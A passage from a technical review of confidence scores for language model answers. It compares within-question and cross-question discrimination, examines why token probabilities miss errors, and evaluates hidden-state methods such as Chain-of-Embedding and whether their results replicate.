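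Some of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which count towards the C-index but not towards within-question AUROC. Removing them leaves 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question, and lowers the average C-index of the logit gap from 0.740 to 0.666. That is 0.05 higher than its within-question AUROC, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. For negative entropy and maximum log probability, the difference is about 0.08 and the interval still excludes zero. For Gemma 4-26B, within-question AUROC is higher than the C-index on all four scores, though the intervals are very wide. The evidence that these scores discriminate weakly within questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always do better across questions.

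### Scores that do better within questions

Taubenfeld and colleagues had already measured within-question discrimination on nine non-reasoning models, sampling 30 answers per question on four benchmarks. They also tested how much each score helps in a vote that weights each answer by its rescaled confidence.

| Confidence score | Calibration error (ECE) | Within-question discrimination | Computation saved in voting |
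|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The saving is relative to a plain majority vote of equal accuracy. For example, a vote of ten answers weighted by P(True) was as accurate as a plain vote of 18.6 answers. The best-calibrated score helped least, but ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by savings. Two rankings of four scores would match by chance one time in 24. The formula that Taubenfeld and colleagues give for within-question discrimination gives no credit for ties, but they probably counted ties as half, because a score with only two values ties so often.

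Trained detectors can do much better on short factual answers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers per question and tested three detectors trained on hidden states. On two sets of questions, within-question AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. One detector, HARP, fell from 0.775 pooled to 0.678 within questions on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, so part of its pooled score came from separating hard questions from easy ones. The paper's own detector fell less, from 0.878 to 0.821.

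The comparison also includes methods that measure disagreement among the samples and give every answer to a question the same score, so their within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. One of them, EigenScore, still reached a pooled AUROC of 0.71 on one dataset.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead controls for difficulty by comparing answers to questions with the same difficulty score. Across nine benchmarks and four models, the average AUROC was 0.74 for the model's stated confidence and 0.78 and 0.79 for two experience-based scores. These figures are well above the within-question results for token probabilities, but the comparisons can pair answers to different questions. If the difficulty score is imprecise, remaining differences in difficulty could raise the figures.

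### Where in the answer the information lies

To locate the two kinds of information, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over different parts of the same answers.

| Part scored | C-index | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Complete answer | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The opening of an answer is almost as good as the complete answer for ranking questions, and even the first 500 tokens give a C-index of 0.691. But the opening is at chance for ranking answers to the same question. Answers average about 10,000 tokens, so a model may not yet have made its mistake in the first thousand.

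The end of an answer still carries information about difficulty, but it also carries information about correctness. The average within-question AUROC is 0.639 for the last 100 tokens and 0.651 for the last 5% of the answer. Results for individual models and benchmarks vary widely, ranging from 0.429 to 0.791 over the last 500 tokens. For Gemma 4-26B, scoring only the last 1,000 tokens lowers within-question AUROC from 0.568 to 0.533.

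The standard baselines gain most from scoring only part of the answer. Using the last 1,000 tokens raises the within-question AUROC of maximum log probability from 0.528 to 0.585, and using the first 1,000 raises its C-index from 0.659 to 0.709. Negative entropy improves by similar amounts. Averaging over the whole answer therefore lowers both metrics, and some of these scores' poor record may come from the averaging rather than the probabilities.

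Zhou and colleagues also scored the reasoning, the summary and the final answer separately. Scoring only the final answer gave the best within-question AUROC for four of the five models, averaging 0.633 across all five. The exception, Gemma 4-E4B, did best with the summary. For ranking questions against one another, every model did better with the reasoning or the summary than with the final answer.

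Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens changed within-question AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.628, so the answer isn't the only source of the late signal. But the answer is usually a few tokens long, so removing it could hardly change an average over 1,000. The results for the four quarters of the summary are more informative, with AUROCs of 0.537, 0.535, 0.568 and 0.621 from first to last. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model commits to a solution near the end, but they note that content changes along with position, so the test can't separate their effects.

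### A sampling method that uses both signals

Majority voting samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one. Zhou and colleagues used the early signal to decide how many answers to sample and the late signal to weight the votes. Their method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), works as follows:

1. Generate complete answers one after another, and compute the mean logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each.
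2. Stop when 32 answers have reached a threshold set for that model on a separate mathematics competition, or when there are 256 answers in total.
3. Rank all the valid answers by their mean logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
4. Give the lowest-ranked answer one vote, the next two votes, and so on, and return the final answer with the most votes.

Kang and colleagues illustrate why weighting votes by certainty rank can work better than a plain vote or taking the most certain answer. In their example, the correct total for a purchase is $64. Six sampled answers, from most to least certain, are 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Both the most certain answer and the most common one are wrong. With rank weighting, 64 wins with nine votes, while 12.5 and 50 get six each.

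In simulations on stored answers, TACS was more accurate than a fixed vote of 256 answers and used 17.6% of the tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 256 | 78.71% | 1.000 |
| Majority of 32 | 78.27% | 0.125 |
| Early stopping rule, plain majority | 78.44% | 0.176 |
| 256 answers, late-weighted vote | 79.71% | 1.000 |
| TACS | 79.54% | 0.176 |

Most of the token savings come from sampling fewer answers, which requires no confidence score. A plain vote over 32 answers uses fewer tokens than TACS and is only 0.44 percentage points less accurate than a vote over 256. The early stopping rule recovers 0.17 points of that loss but uses 41% more tokens than the fixed 32-answer vote. Late weighting then adds 1.10 points, which is most of the gain in accuracy. Testing a late-weighted vote over a fixed 32 answers would show more clearly whether the early signal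 justifies the extra tokens.

The gains from late weighting also depend on the model. With the stopping rule, late weighting adds 2.58 points for Gemma 4-E4B but nothing for Gemma 4-26B, where a plain vote is already correct 90.9% of the time.

### Which ability each use needs

| Use | What the system compares | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Answers to different questions | Either |
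| Routing to a stronger model | Questions | Cross-question |
| Deciding how many answers to sample | Questions | Cross-question |
| Choosing or weighting candidate answers | Answers to one question | Within-question |
| Reward in training, relative to other answers to the question | Answers to one question | Within-question |

The early signal helps with routing because the system can stop a weak model after 1,000 tokens and pass the question on, instead of waiting for the full answer.

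Choosing a single candidate is the most demanding use of a confidence score. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, returning the answer with the highest self-certainty out of 256 was 73.85% accurate, almost five percentage points below a plain majority vote. Kang and colleagues also found that this kind of selection does worse than majority voting on mathematics.

The normal model used earlier for AUROC shows why. Suppose a model samples 256 answers to a question with two possible answers, 60% of its samples are right on average, and the score has a within-question AUROC of 0.615. A majority vote is right more than 99% of the time, but the highest-scoring answer is right only about 83% of the time. If 40% of samples are right instead, the majority is almost always wrong, while the highest-scoring answer is right about 68% of the time. A weak score is therefore most useful when the majority is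 wrong, but it lowers accuracy if it replaces a majority that is right.

Voting accuracy is also a poor measure of the score. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five answers give the same wrong result. If the correct answer scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the score ranks the answers perfectly, but the wrong result still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Some training methods reward a model for answers that are more certain than its other answers to the same question. This comparison cancels out any part of the score that reflects only the question's difficulty. Maximum log probability has a within-question AUROC of 0.471 for Gemma 4-26B, so a reward based on it would favour wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

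### Is the pooled figure enough for a single answer?

A user who sees one answer per question might reasonably object that the distinction doesn't matter, because withholding an answer because the question is hard prevents an error just as effectively as finding the mistake.

The two targets become the same when a model always gives the same answer to a question, because whether that answer is right then depends only on the question. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies answers to financial questions that a model repeated in all eight of its samples. On one benchmark, probes trained on hidden states from before the model generated anything separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. Including the answer gave a smaller further improvement for two of the three model families.

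The objection is sound for abstention, provided that the questions in use vary in difficulty as much as those in the test. Suppose a score equals each question's true success rate r and contains no other information. If the model answers many questions once each, with average accuracy a, then

AUROC = ½ + E|r − r′| / (4a(1 − a))

where E|r − r′| is the average difference in success rate between two randomly chosen questions. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the AUROC is 0.83. If they are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, it is only 0.57, even though the score still measures difficulty perfectly. A company whose users all ask similar questions could therefore see much worse results than a varied benchmark suggests, and mixing whole datasets in a test increases the spread further.

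The pooled figure also stops being enough if the user asks for a second attempt and has to choose between the two answers.

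## Why token probabilities can miss a wrong answer

A score computed from token probabilities misses an error when the model assigns a wrong answer as high a probability as a right one. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for this. Some apply to scores averaged over a whole chain of thought and others to the probability of a final answer only a few tokens long, so several can be true at once.

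### Different wordings share the probability

A model splits probability between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows how this raises entropy.

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. A model that gave the same three probabilities to Paris, Rome and London would have the same entropy, though it would be much less certain which city is the capital. Adding together the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

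Kuhn and colleagues tested entropy over meanings on trivia questions and on questions about a passage, using Meta's OPT models. Entropy over meanings predicted accuracy better than entropy over strings did, and by a wider margin in larger models. Both entropies can be computed from the same sampled answers, so the improvement probably comes from grouping by meaning. The grouping was fairly reliable. When the researchers labelled 300 outputs by hand, they found that the classifier that judged whether two answers meant the same thing was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

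However, these answers were short, and a chain of thought contains many more words that could change without affecting the result. Kuhn and colleagues expect grouping to reduce the influence of such words but don't demonstrate it, and they acknowledge that their method still gives unimportant tokens too much weight.

Varied wording affects right and wrong answers alike, so it should act mostly as noise. Under the equal-variance normal model, adding noise as large as the original spread within each class lowers an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.68. Such noise can bring AUROC closer to 0.5 but not below it. Varied wording could therefore explain the AUROC of 0.44 for perplexity on templated mathematics problems only if wrong answers also tend to use more predictable phrasing.

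Scoring only the final answer should remove most of the noise from wording, because a number or an option letter leaves little room for rephrasing. But the final-answer scores that Zhou and colleagues tested were still weak at ranking answers to the same question, so something other than wording must explain most of the remaining weakness.

### Averaging dilutes the decisive token

Suppose a wrong answer and a right answer are each 200 tokens long. The wrong answer has one uncertain token, where the model picks the wrong number to subtract. The right answer has ten uncertain tokens, but they are all harmless choices of wording, such as between "so" and "therefore".

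| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with probability 0.98 | 199 | 190 |
| Remaining tokens | one at 0.40 | ten at 0.50 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| Mean probability | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| Minimum probability | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both averages rank the wrong answer as more certain. Lowering one token from 0.98 to 0.40 adds only 0.0045 to the mean negative log-likelihood, while each wording choice at 0.50 adds 0.0034, so two harmless wording choices raise the mean more than the token that made the answer wrong. The wrong answer would have the worse average in this example only if its decisive token had a probability below 0.12%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would generate one that improbable only if there were more than 850 candidates, none of them more probable.

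The minimum probability ranks these two answers correctly. But if one of the harmless choices in the right answer had a probability of 0.35, the minimum would rank them the wrong way round too.

The most direct evidence that averaging loses information comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared different parts of the same answers. In 13 of 15 model-benchmark combinations, maximum log probability separated right from wrong answers to the same question better when computed over the last 1,000 tokens than over the full answer. The same was true of negative entropy in 14 of 15 combinations, but of the logit gap and self-certainty in only nine.

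This experiment shows that some tokens are more useful than others, but it doesn't show that the error lies in one token. The last 1,000 tokens might help because they include the model's final check, or because they leave out a long, uninformative opening. Dilution also explains a missed error only if the model was uncertain when it made the mistake. If it generated the wrong number with a probability of 0.98, neither taking the minimum nor reweighting the tokens would reveal the error. A direct test would be to mark the first false step in each wrong answer and compare its token probabilities with those of correct steps.

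### Later tokens depend on earlier mistakes

If a model leaves out the baking in the duck-egg problem from GSM8K, it writes that 13 eggs remain. It then correctly calculates 13 × 2 = 26. The model may give the wrong answer, 26, a very high probability because it follows from the text already written.

In symbols, the probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all possible chains of thought r:

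P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing a chain of reasoning that leads to 18 and a 40% chance of writing one that leads to 26. After writing either chain, it gives that chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. Over all chains, the probability of 26 is about 0.40. But a confidence score computed from the final answer's tokens uses P(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given the question and the one chain the model wrote, so the score is 0.99 whichever answer appears.

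Welch and colleagues call this effect implicit answer conditioning and tested it on models that take images as well as text. The scores they tested cover only the final answer, which averages between one and four tokens. With InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, adding a chain of thought made the answer's probability much less useful for detecting wrong answers. Its prediction rejection ratio (PRR) fell from 0.747 to 0.153, while accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%.

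Researchers cut off each chain of thought at successive points and, at each one, measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, this probability rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Token probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones when both groups rise by the same average amount. If every right answer goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and every wrong one from 0.4 to 0.6, the right answers still score higher. The ranking gets worse if probabilities bunch together near 1, or if some answers gain more than others for reasons unrelated to correctness. Repetition appears to be one such reason, since Welch and colleagues found that answers mentioned more often in the chain of thought had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers alone.

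A correlation with repetition doesn't prove causation, so the researchers replaced every mention of the predicted answer in the chain of thought with a mask marker and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista and on OK-VQA, whose questions about images require outside knowledge. It includes only questions where the chain of thought mentions the answer.

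| Benchmark and score | No chain of thought | Full chain of thought | Answer mentions masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, answer probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, mean entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista, answer probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, mean entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the chain of thought almost restored the usefulness of the answer's probability, while masking random tokens did little. On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and masking random tokens made the score worse, probably because it damaged the calculation. Comparing the two masked versions may therefore be fairer than comparing either with the full chain of thought. The results without a chain of thought are only a rough target, because the model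 gave different answers, with a different accuracy, when it didn't use one.

For each of 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues asked the same model to reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to almost 1. Its accuracy did not improve, so they attribute the rise to the model repeating its earlier answer.

These results may not fully apply to text. A picture can remain ambiguous even when the chain of thought describes it clearly, so the gap between confidence and correctness could be larger for image questions than for text questions.

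Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for a related pattern in text. They computed the mean and maximum of five uncertainty measures, including entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities. They then trained a logistic regression on answers marked right or wrong to predict errors from these ten numbers. They repeated this for the first 128 tokens of each answer, for longer openings up to 2,048 tokens, and for the full chain of thought.

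In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, scoring only an opening portion of the text detected wrong answers better than scoring all of it. Thoria and colleagues call these cases committed failures and conclude that the model commits to a wrong path early and that later tokens add noise. They call the other nine cases persistent uncertainty, and expected the full text to work best there.

The evidence for early commitment is weaker than the headline result suggests. Thoria and colleagues count all 14 committed cases as successful predictions, but they had classified those cases as committed because an opening did better. Choosing the best of up to six openings also favours this result. The pooled improvement in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020).

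Question difficulty could also explain this pattern. Thoria and colleagues scored one answer per question, so an answer's opening could predict correctness by reflecting how hard the question was. In Zhou and colleagues' reasoning models, the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty but ranked answers to the same question no better than chance. Dilution is another possible cause, since uninformative later tokens would weaken an informative early average even if the model never committed to a wrong path.

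If a model commits to a wrong answer, repeated sampling should often reproduce it, so agreement between samples should fail to expose the error. Thoria and colleagues tested agreement across 15 answers to graduate-level science questions. Agreement had an AUPR of about 0.78 for Gemma 4-31B, their example of a committed model, and about the same in two examples of persistent uncertainty. Uncertainty measures from one answer reached only about 0.42. The committed case doesn't support the prediction, though it is a weak test because its confidence interval included zero.

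Dependence on earlier text also doesn't explain the first mistake, because there was no earlier error to agree with when the model wrote that 13 eggs remained. This dependence best explains the scores on the final answer and the long run of confident tokens after the mistake. If the score is an average over all the tokens, those confident tokens dilute any uncertainty at the mistake.

### Digits, symbols and word endings score higher

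A token's probability depends partly on what kind of token it is. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6.6 billion generated tokens by the characters they contain. The last column of the table is the exponential of the average maximum log probability across five models and three benchmarks.

| Token type | Share of tokens | Typical top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 42% | 0.77 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 23% | 0.89 |
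| Mathematical symbols and variables | 20% | 0.93 |
| Tokens containing digits | 15% | 0.98 |

The order makes sense if digits are often copied from the question or determined by a calculation, whereas many different words could continue a sentence. An answer's score therefore depends on its mix of tokens. With the averages above, an answer made of 60% words and 40% digits would have a mean −log top probability of 0.167. Reversing the proportions would lower it to 0.119, even though the model was equally certain of each type of token in both answers. A wrong answer full of calculations can therefore get a more confident score than a right answer written mostly in prose.

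Token probabilities also vary with position inside a word. In words split into two tokens, the first token had a typical top probability of 0.80 and the second 0.98. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first token helps select the word and the rest complete its spelling. Averaging over tokens therefore gives extra weight to long or unusual words, much of it on tokens that are easy to predict.

Correcting for these differences helped only slightly, which suggests that they are not a major cause of missed errors. Zhou and colleagues first removed the later pieces of words and numbers. This improved within-question AUROC in six to eight of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, depending on the score, with an average gain of at most 0.003. Removing tokens with digits, along with a small residual category, helped in eight or nine combinations and raised the average by at most 0.008.

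The results differed even between two years of the same mathematics competition. For the logit gap, removing digits raised within-question AUROC by 0.025 on AIME 2024 but by less than 0.001 on AIME 2025. These results weaken the explanation, but they don't cover symbols or formatting, which Zhou and colleagues didn't try removing. Removing digits is also an awkward test because it takes out tokens with inflated scores, which in mathematics may include the error itself.

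Giving each of the four token types a quarter of the total weight avoids that problem. For the logit gap, this raised the average within-question AUROC from 0.615 to 0.626, with gains for four of the five models. The C-index, which measures how well the scores rank questions by difficulty, rose for all five models, from 0.738 to 0.760 on average. The mix of tokens therefore has some effect, but even after correcting for it, the score is still poor at finding the right answer to a given question.

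### Length and difficulty change the average

Kuhn and colleagues point out that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length assumes that the answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. They consider this assumption reasonable in some cases but not others, and say the method has little theoretical justification, though it works in practice.

The assumption can fail in either direction, because predictable extra tokens make an answer look more certain, but a few uncertain ones can make it look less certain. If a 200-token answer has a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.050 and the model adds 180 tokens with probability 0.98 each and 20 with probability 0.40 each, the mean rises to 0.080.

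Uncertain additions of this kind may be common in reasoning models. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) studied six models trained from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They found that longer chains of thought contain more forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", which appear where the next-token distribution is spread out and the text could take a different direction. They also cite earlier studies which found that reasoning models write longer chains for wrong answers. In such models, this extra length should make token probabilities averaged over the whole chain better at detecting errors.

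Welch and colleagues found a similar relation for scores on the final answer. After they controlled for correctness, longer chains of thought went with lower confidence. If length had caused the overconfidence they observed, longer chains would have gone with higher confidence, so this result is evidence against that explanation.

The relation between length and correctness also depends on training. Devic and colleagues found that length was of little use for predicting correctness before the models had reasoning training but became informative afterwards, even when they adjusted for difficulty. A length correction fitted to an ordinary model could therefore be wrong for a reasoning model derived from it.

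Thoria and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length by deleting everything after the final answer. This prevents a long explanation after the answer from affecting the average, but right and wrong answers can still differ in how much reasoning comes before it.

A score that mainly tracks difficulty will give high confidence to a wrong answer on an easy question. But within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question, so difficulty can't explain a low value.

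Answers to the same question can still differ in length. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens means every answer longer than that is scored on the same number of tokens, so removing length differences could explain the improvement. But it also leaves out most of the reasoning, which could explain the improvement too. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length to the same question would separate the two explanations.

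### Post-training concentrates the distribution

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it in post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it for responses that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. Both methods can concentrate probability on fewer continuations.

A simple case shows how reward can remove information about uncertainty. Suppose a model's information supports answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

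0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The reward is highest when q = 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. It would do the same if the evidence made A 95% likely to be correct. The model could then give its answer a probability close to 1 whether the risk of error is 30% or 5%. Real training doesn't usually reach this limit, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

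Direct measurements show that the distribution does narrow. Thoria and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenghao Yang, Sida Li and Ari Holtzman, which measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. Training models to follow instructions and preferences reduced it by a factor of two to five, and by a factor of up to ten at the start of a response.

Narrowing a model's distribution does not necessarily make its probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The temperature scaling that Wang and colleagues tested also narrows every distribution, yet it barely changed the AUROC of maximum probability on mathematics. To worsen the ranking, post-training would have to raise the probabilities of wrong answers relative to those of right ones, or bring both so close to 1 that their order becomes mostly noise.

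Devic and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases entropy at forking tokens, where the reasoning can branch, which may encourage the model to explore different solutions. They also found that the confidence a model states in words became more informative after this training in five of their six models. Post-training may therefore improve stated confidence while making token probabilities a worse signal.

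Welch and colleagues provide a partial before-and-after test of how reasoning training affects ranking. They compare the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B with the "Thinking" version, which Alibaba built from the same base model and trained to reason. The table gives the PRR of mean entropy over the final answer. Oxford-IIIT Pet tests breed identification from photographs of animals, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions presented as images.

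| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned, no chain of thought | Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| MathVista | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |

Welch and colleagues compare the Thinking version with the instruction-tuned model answering directly, so their difference combines the effect of training with the effect of writing a chain of thought. The last two columns show the effect of training more clearly, because both models reason before answering. On three benchmarks, the entropy score is worse after reasoning training, but this additional drop is smaller than the one caused by prompting for a chain of thought. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the entropy score is slightly better after training.

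Even this comparison is confounded, because the Thinking version writes much longer chains of thought, averaging 1,373 tokens on MathVista against 168 for the other model, and the two models used different sampling settings. Both had already gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning. Measuring AUROC on the same questions after pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would show which stage lowers it.

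### Which explanations have the best causal evidence?

There is good evidence for a proposed cause if changing it, while keeping the answers and their marks fixed, changes how well the score ranks the answers. The table orders the explanations by how closely the evidence for each meets that standard.

| Rank | Explanation | What the test changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on earlier text | Mentions of the answer in the chain of thought | One image-and-text model, weaker result on mathematics |
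| 2 | Averaging | Which tokens count | Changes position and content together |
| 3 | Wording | Whether answers with one meaning count together | Short factual answers |
| 4 | Token type and position in a word | The weight of each type, or its removal | Small and inconsistent effects |
| 5 | Post-training | Reasoning training on one base model | Answers, length and sampling settings also change |
| 6 | Length | Nothing directly | Mostly correlations |

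The masking experiment is the strongest evidence because its random control separates the effect of removing mentions of the answer from the effect of removing text in general. However, it supports a claim about final-answer scores, while most baselines in the 2024 comparison were averages over the whole response. The evidence on averaging is more relevant to those baselines, and it covers five text-based reasoning models.

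Token type ranks below wording because Zhou and colleagues' corrections for it change the ranking of answers only slightly. They did test it on far more data, and their results leave little doubt that digits and word endings have higher probabilities. Post-training ranks above length because Alibaba changed the training, whereas the studies of length compare answers that happened to be long or short.

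## Scores computed from hidden states

A language model computes each next-token distribution from the hidden state after its last layer. Hidden states therefore contain at least as much information as token probabilities, and may contain more that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Some methods try to extract this information with a fixed formula, which doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. Others train a probe on marked answers.

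### How Chain-of-Embedding works

Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, scores a single answer by how its hidden states change from layer to layer. Let z_l^t be the hidden state of token t after layer l, where layer 0 is the input embedding. For an answer of T tokens from a model with L layers, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens at each layer, h_l = (1/T) Σ_t z_l^t. This gives a chain of L + 1 vectors.
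2. Measure the length of each move, M_l = ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖, and the angle A_l between h_l and h_{l+1}.
3. Measure the direct distance M* and the direct angle A* between the first vector and the last, and use them to normalise the moves.
4. Combine the lengths and angles in one of two ways.

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ_l (M_l / M* − A_l / A*)

CoE-C = (1/L) √[(Σ_l m_l cos A_l)² + (Σ_l m_l sin A_l)²], where m_l = M_l / M*

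The scores are normalised because the distance between the first and last hidden states varies from answer to answer. The CoE-C formula follows the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' appendix. Their main text omits the division by M*, and this omission could change how answers rank.

For example, in a model with two layers and two-dimensional hidden states, two answers could both start at (3, 0) and end at (0, 3), differing only in the middle vector. Both would have a direct distance of 4.24 and a direct angle of 90°.

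| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle vector | (4, 4) | (1, −1) |
| Lengths of the two moves | 4.12, 4.12 | 2.24, 4.12 |
| Angles | 45°, 45° | 45°, 135° |
| Lengths divided by 4.24 | 0.972, 0.972 | 0.527, 0.972 |
| Angles divided by 90° | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| CoE-R | 0.472 | −0.251 |
| CoE-C | 0.972 | 0.553 |

Both scores rank Answer A higher. Its path makes a long detour but turns no more than necessary, while Answer B's path first turns away from its destination. The moves along a path always add up to at least the direct distance, and the angles add up to at least the direct angle, so CoE-R compares the detour in length with the detour in angle.

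CoE-C treats each move as an arrow with length m_l and direction A_l, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average. Rotating every arrow by the same amount doesn't change that length. If both angles in Answer A had been 80° and the lengths had stayed the same, CoE-C would still be 0.972. The score therefore falls when the angles differ between layers, not whenever they are large, although Wang and colleagues say it falls as the angles grow.

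They also prove that lengthening one move raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R, and conclude that CoE-C is more robust to outliers. The inequality is correct but doesn't establish robustness, because ranking depends on how large a change is relative to the spread of the scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would also make every change smaller, without affecting its AUROC.

### Results on seven models

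In the 2024 comparison, both versions of CoE had a higher average AUROC than the token-level baselines in every subject. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 / 79.8% | 0.694 / 76.0% | 0.752 / 72.6% |
| Reasoning | 0.552 / 92.9% | 0.632 / 89.0% | 0.635 / 88.0% |
| Knowledge | 0.549 / 91.9% | 0.637 / 86.4% | 0.639 / 85.2% |
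| Reading comprehension | 0.590 / 89.1% | 0.665 / 84.1% | 0.650 / 83.9% |

The improvement still leaves most errors undetected. If a model is right half the time, a CoE-C filter that keeps 95% of the right answers raises accuracy among the answers it keeps to 57% on mathematics and 52% on reasoning.

Wang and colleagues report that CoE's AUROC on mathematics is 9.8 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's. The baseline they used for that figure, a method that alters the prompt and compares the answers, had an AUROC of 0.654. Entropy did slightly better, and CoE's gain over it is 9.1 points. For each subject, they also calculated the gain from whichever version of CoE did better, which can't be known without marked answers.

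The average for reasoning combines two benchmarks, TheoremQA and CommonsenseQA. For Llama3-8B, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.605 on TheoremQA and averaged 0.559 across the two, so its AUROC on CommonsenseQA must have been about 0.51. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage was larger on difficult benchmarks and suggest that harder problems produce more complex paths.

### Where the scores fail

The worst result was for Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, where CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384 and an FPR95 of 96.8%. For the same model on knowledge, CoE-R was at chance (AUROC 0.495), while entropy had an AUROC of 0.604.

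Used alone, the length part of the score had an AUROC of 0.749 on those mathematics answers. The angle part must therefore have outweighed it and pushed the ranking in the wrong direction. CoE-C, which responds only to differences between angles, had an AUROC of 0.772. This one model also accounts for nearly all of CoE-C's advantage over CoE-R on mathematics. Without it, CoE-C would average 0.749 and CoE-R 0.745.

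For some models, CoE-C is close to a measure of length alone. In the ablation that tested each part separately, the AUROC of CoE-C for Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B was within 0.016 of the length-only AUROC in all four subjects. The angles mattered more for Llama2-7B, raising the AUROC on reading comprehension from 0.466 to 0.555.

Miao and colleagues recalculated CoE for the *Circe* paper and found further failures. For Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.605 and CoE-C 0.620, both below entropy's 0.633. The difference in FPR95 was larger, with 86.6% for CoE-R and 88.7% for CoE-C against 78.4% for entropy. For Qwen2-1.5B on knowledge, both CoE scores were at chance, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.608. Neither model was among the seven in the 2024 comparison, so tuning or selection on those seven may have favoured CoE.

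### Do the results replicate?

*STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested CoE on four multiple-choice benchmarks, three of which were in the 2024 comparison. Its Llama3-8B results on two of those three, MMLU and Belebele, can be compared directly with the two earlier sets of results. The table gives the AUROC of CoE-R, then of CoE-C.

| Benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
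|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH | 0.725 / 0.731 | 0.732 / 0.740 | not tested |
| MMLU | 0.642 / 0.625 | 0.602 / 0.557 | 0.592 / 0.536 |
| Belebele | 0.648 / 0.585 | 0.686 / 0.611 | 0.597 / 0.529 |

The mathematics results replicate well. The MMLU results are lower in both later papers, especially for CoE-C. Yu and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the average AUROC across them was 0.578 for CoE-R, 0.566 for CoE-C and 0.533 for entropy. CoE still had an advantage, but it was about half as large as the original or less.

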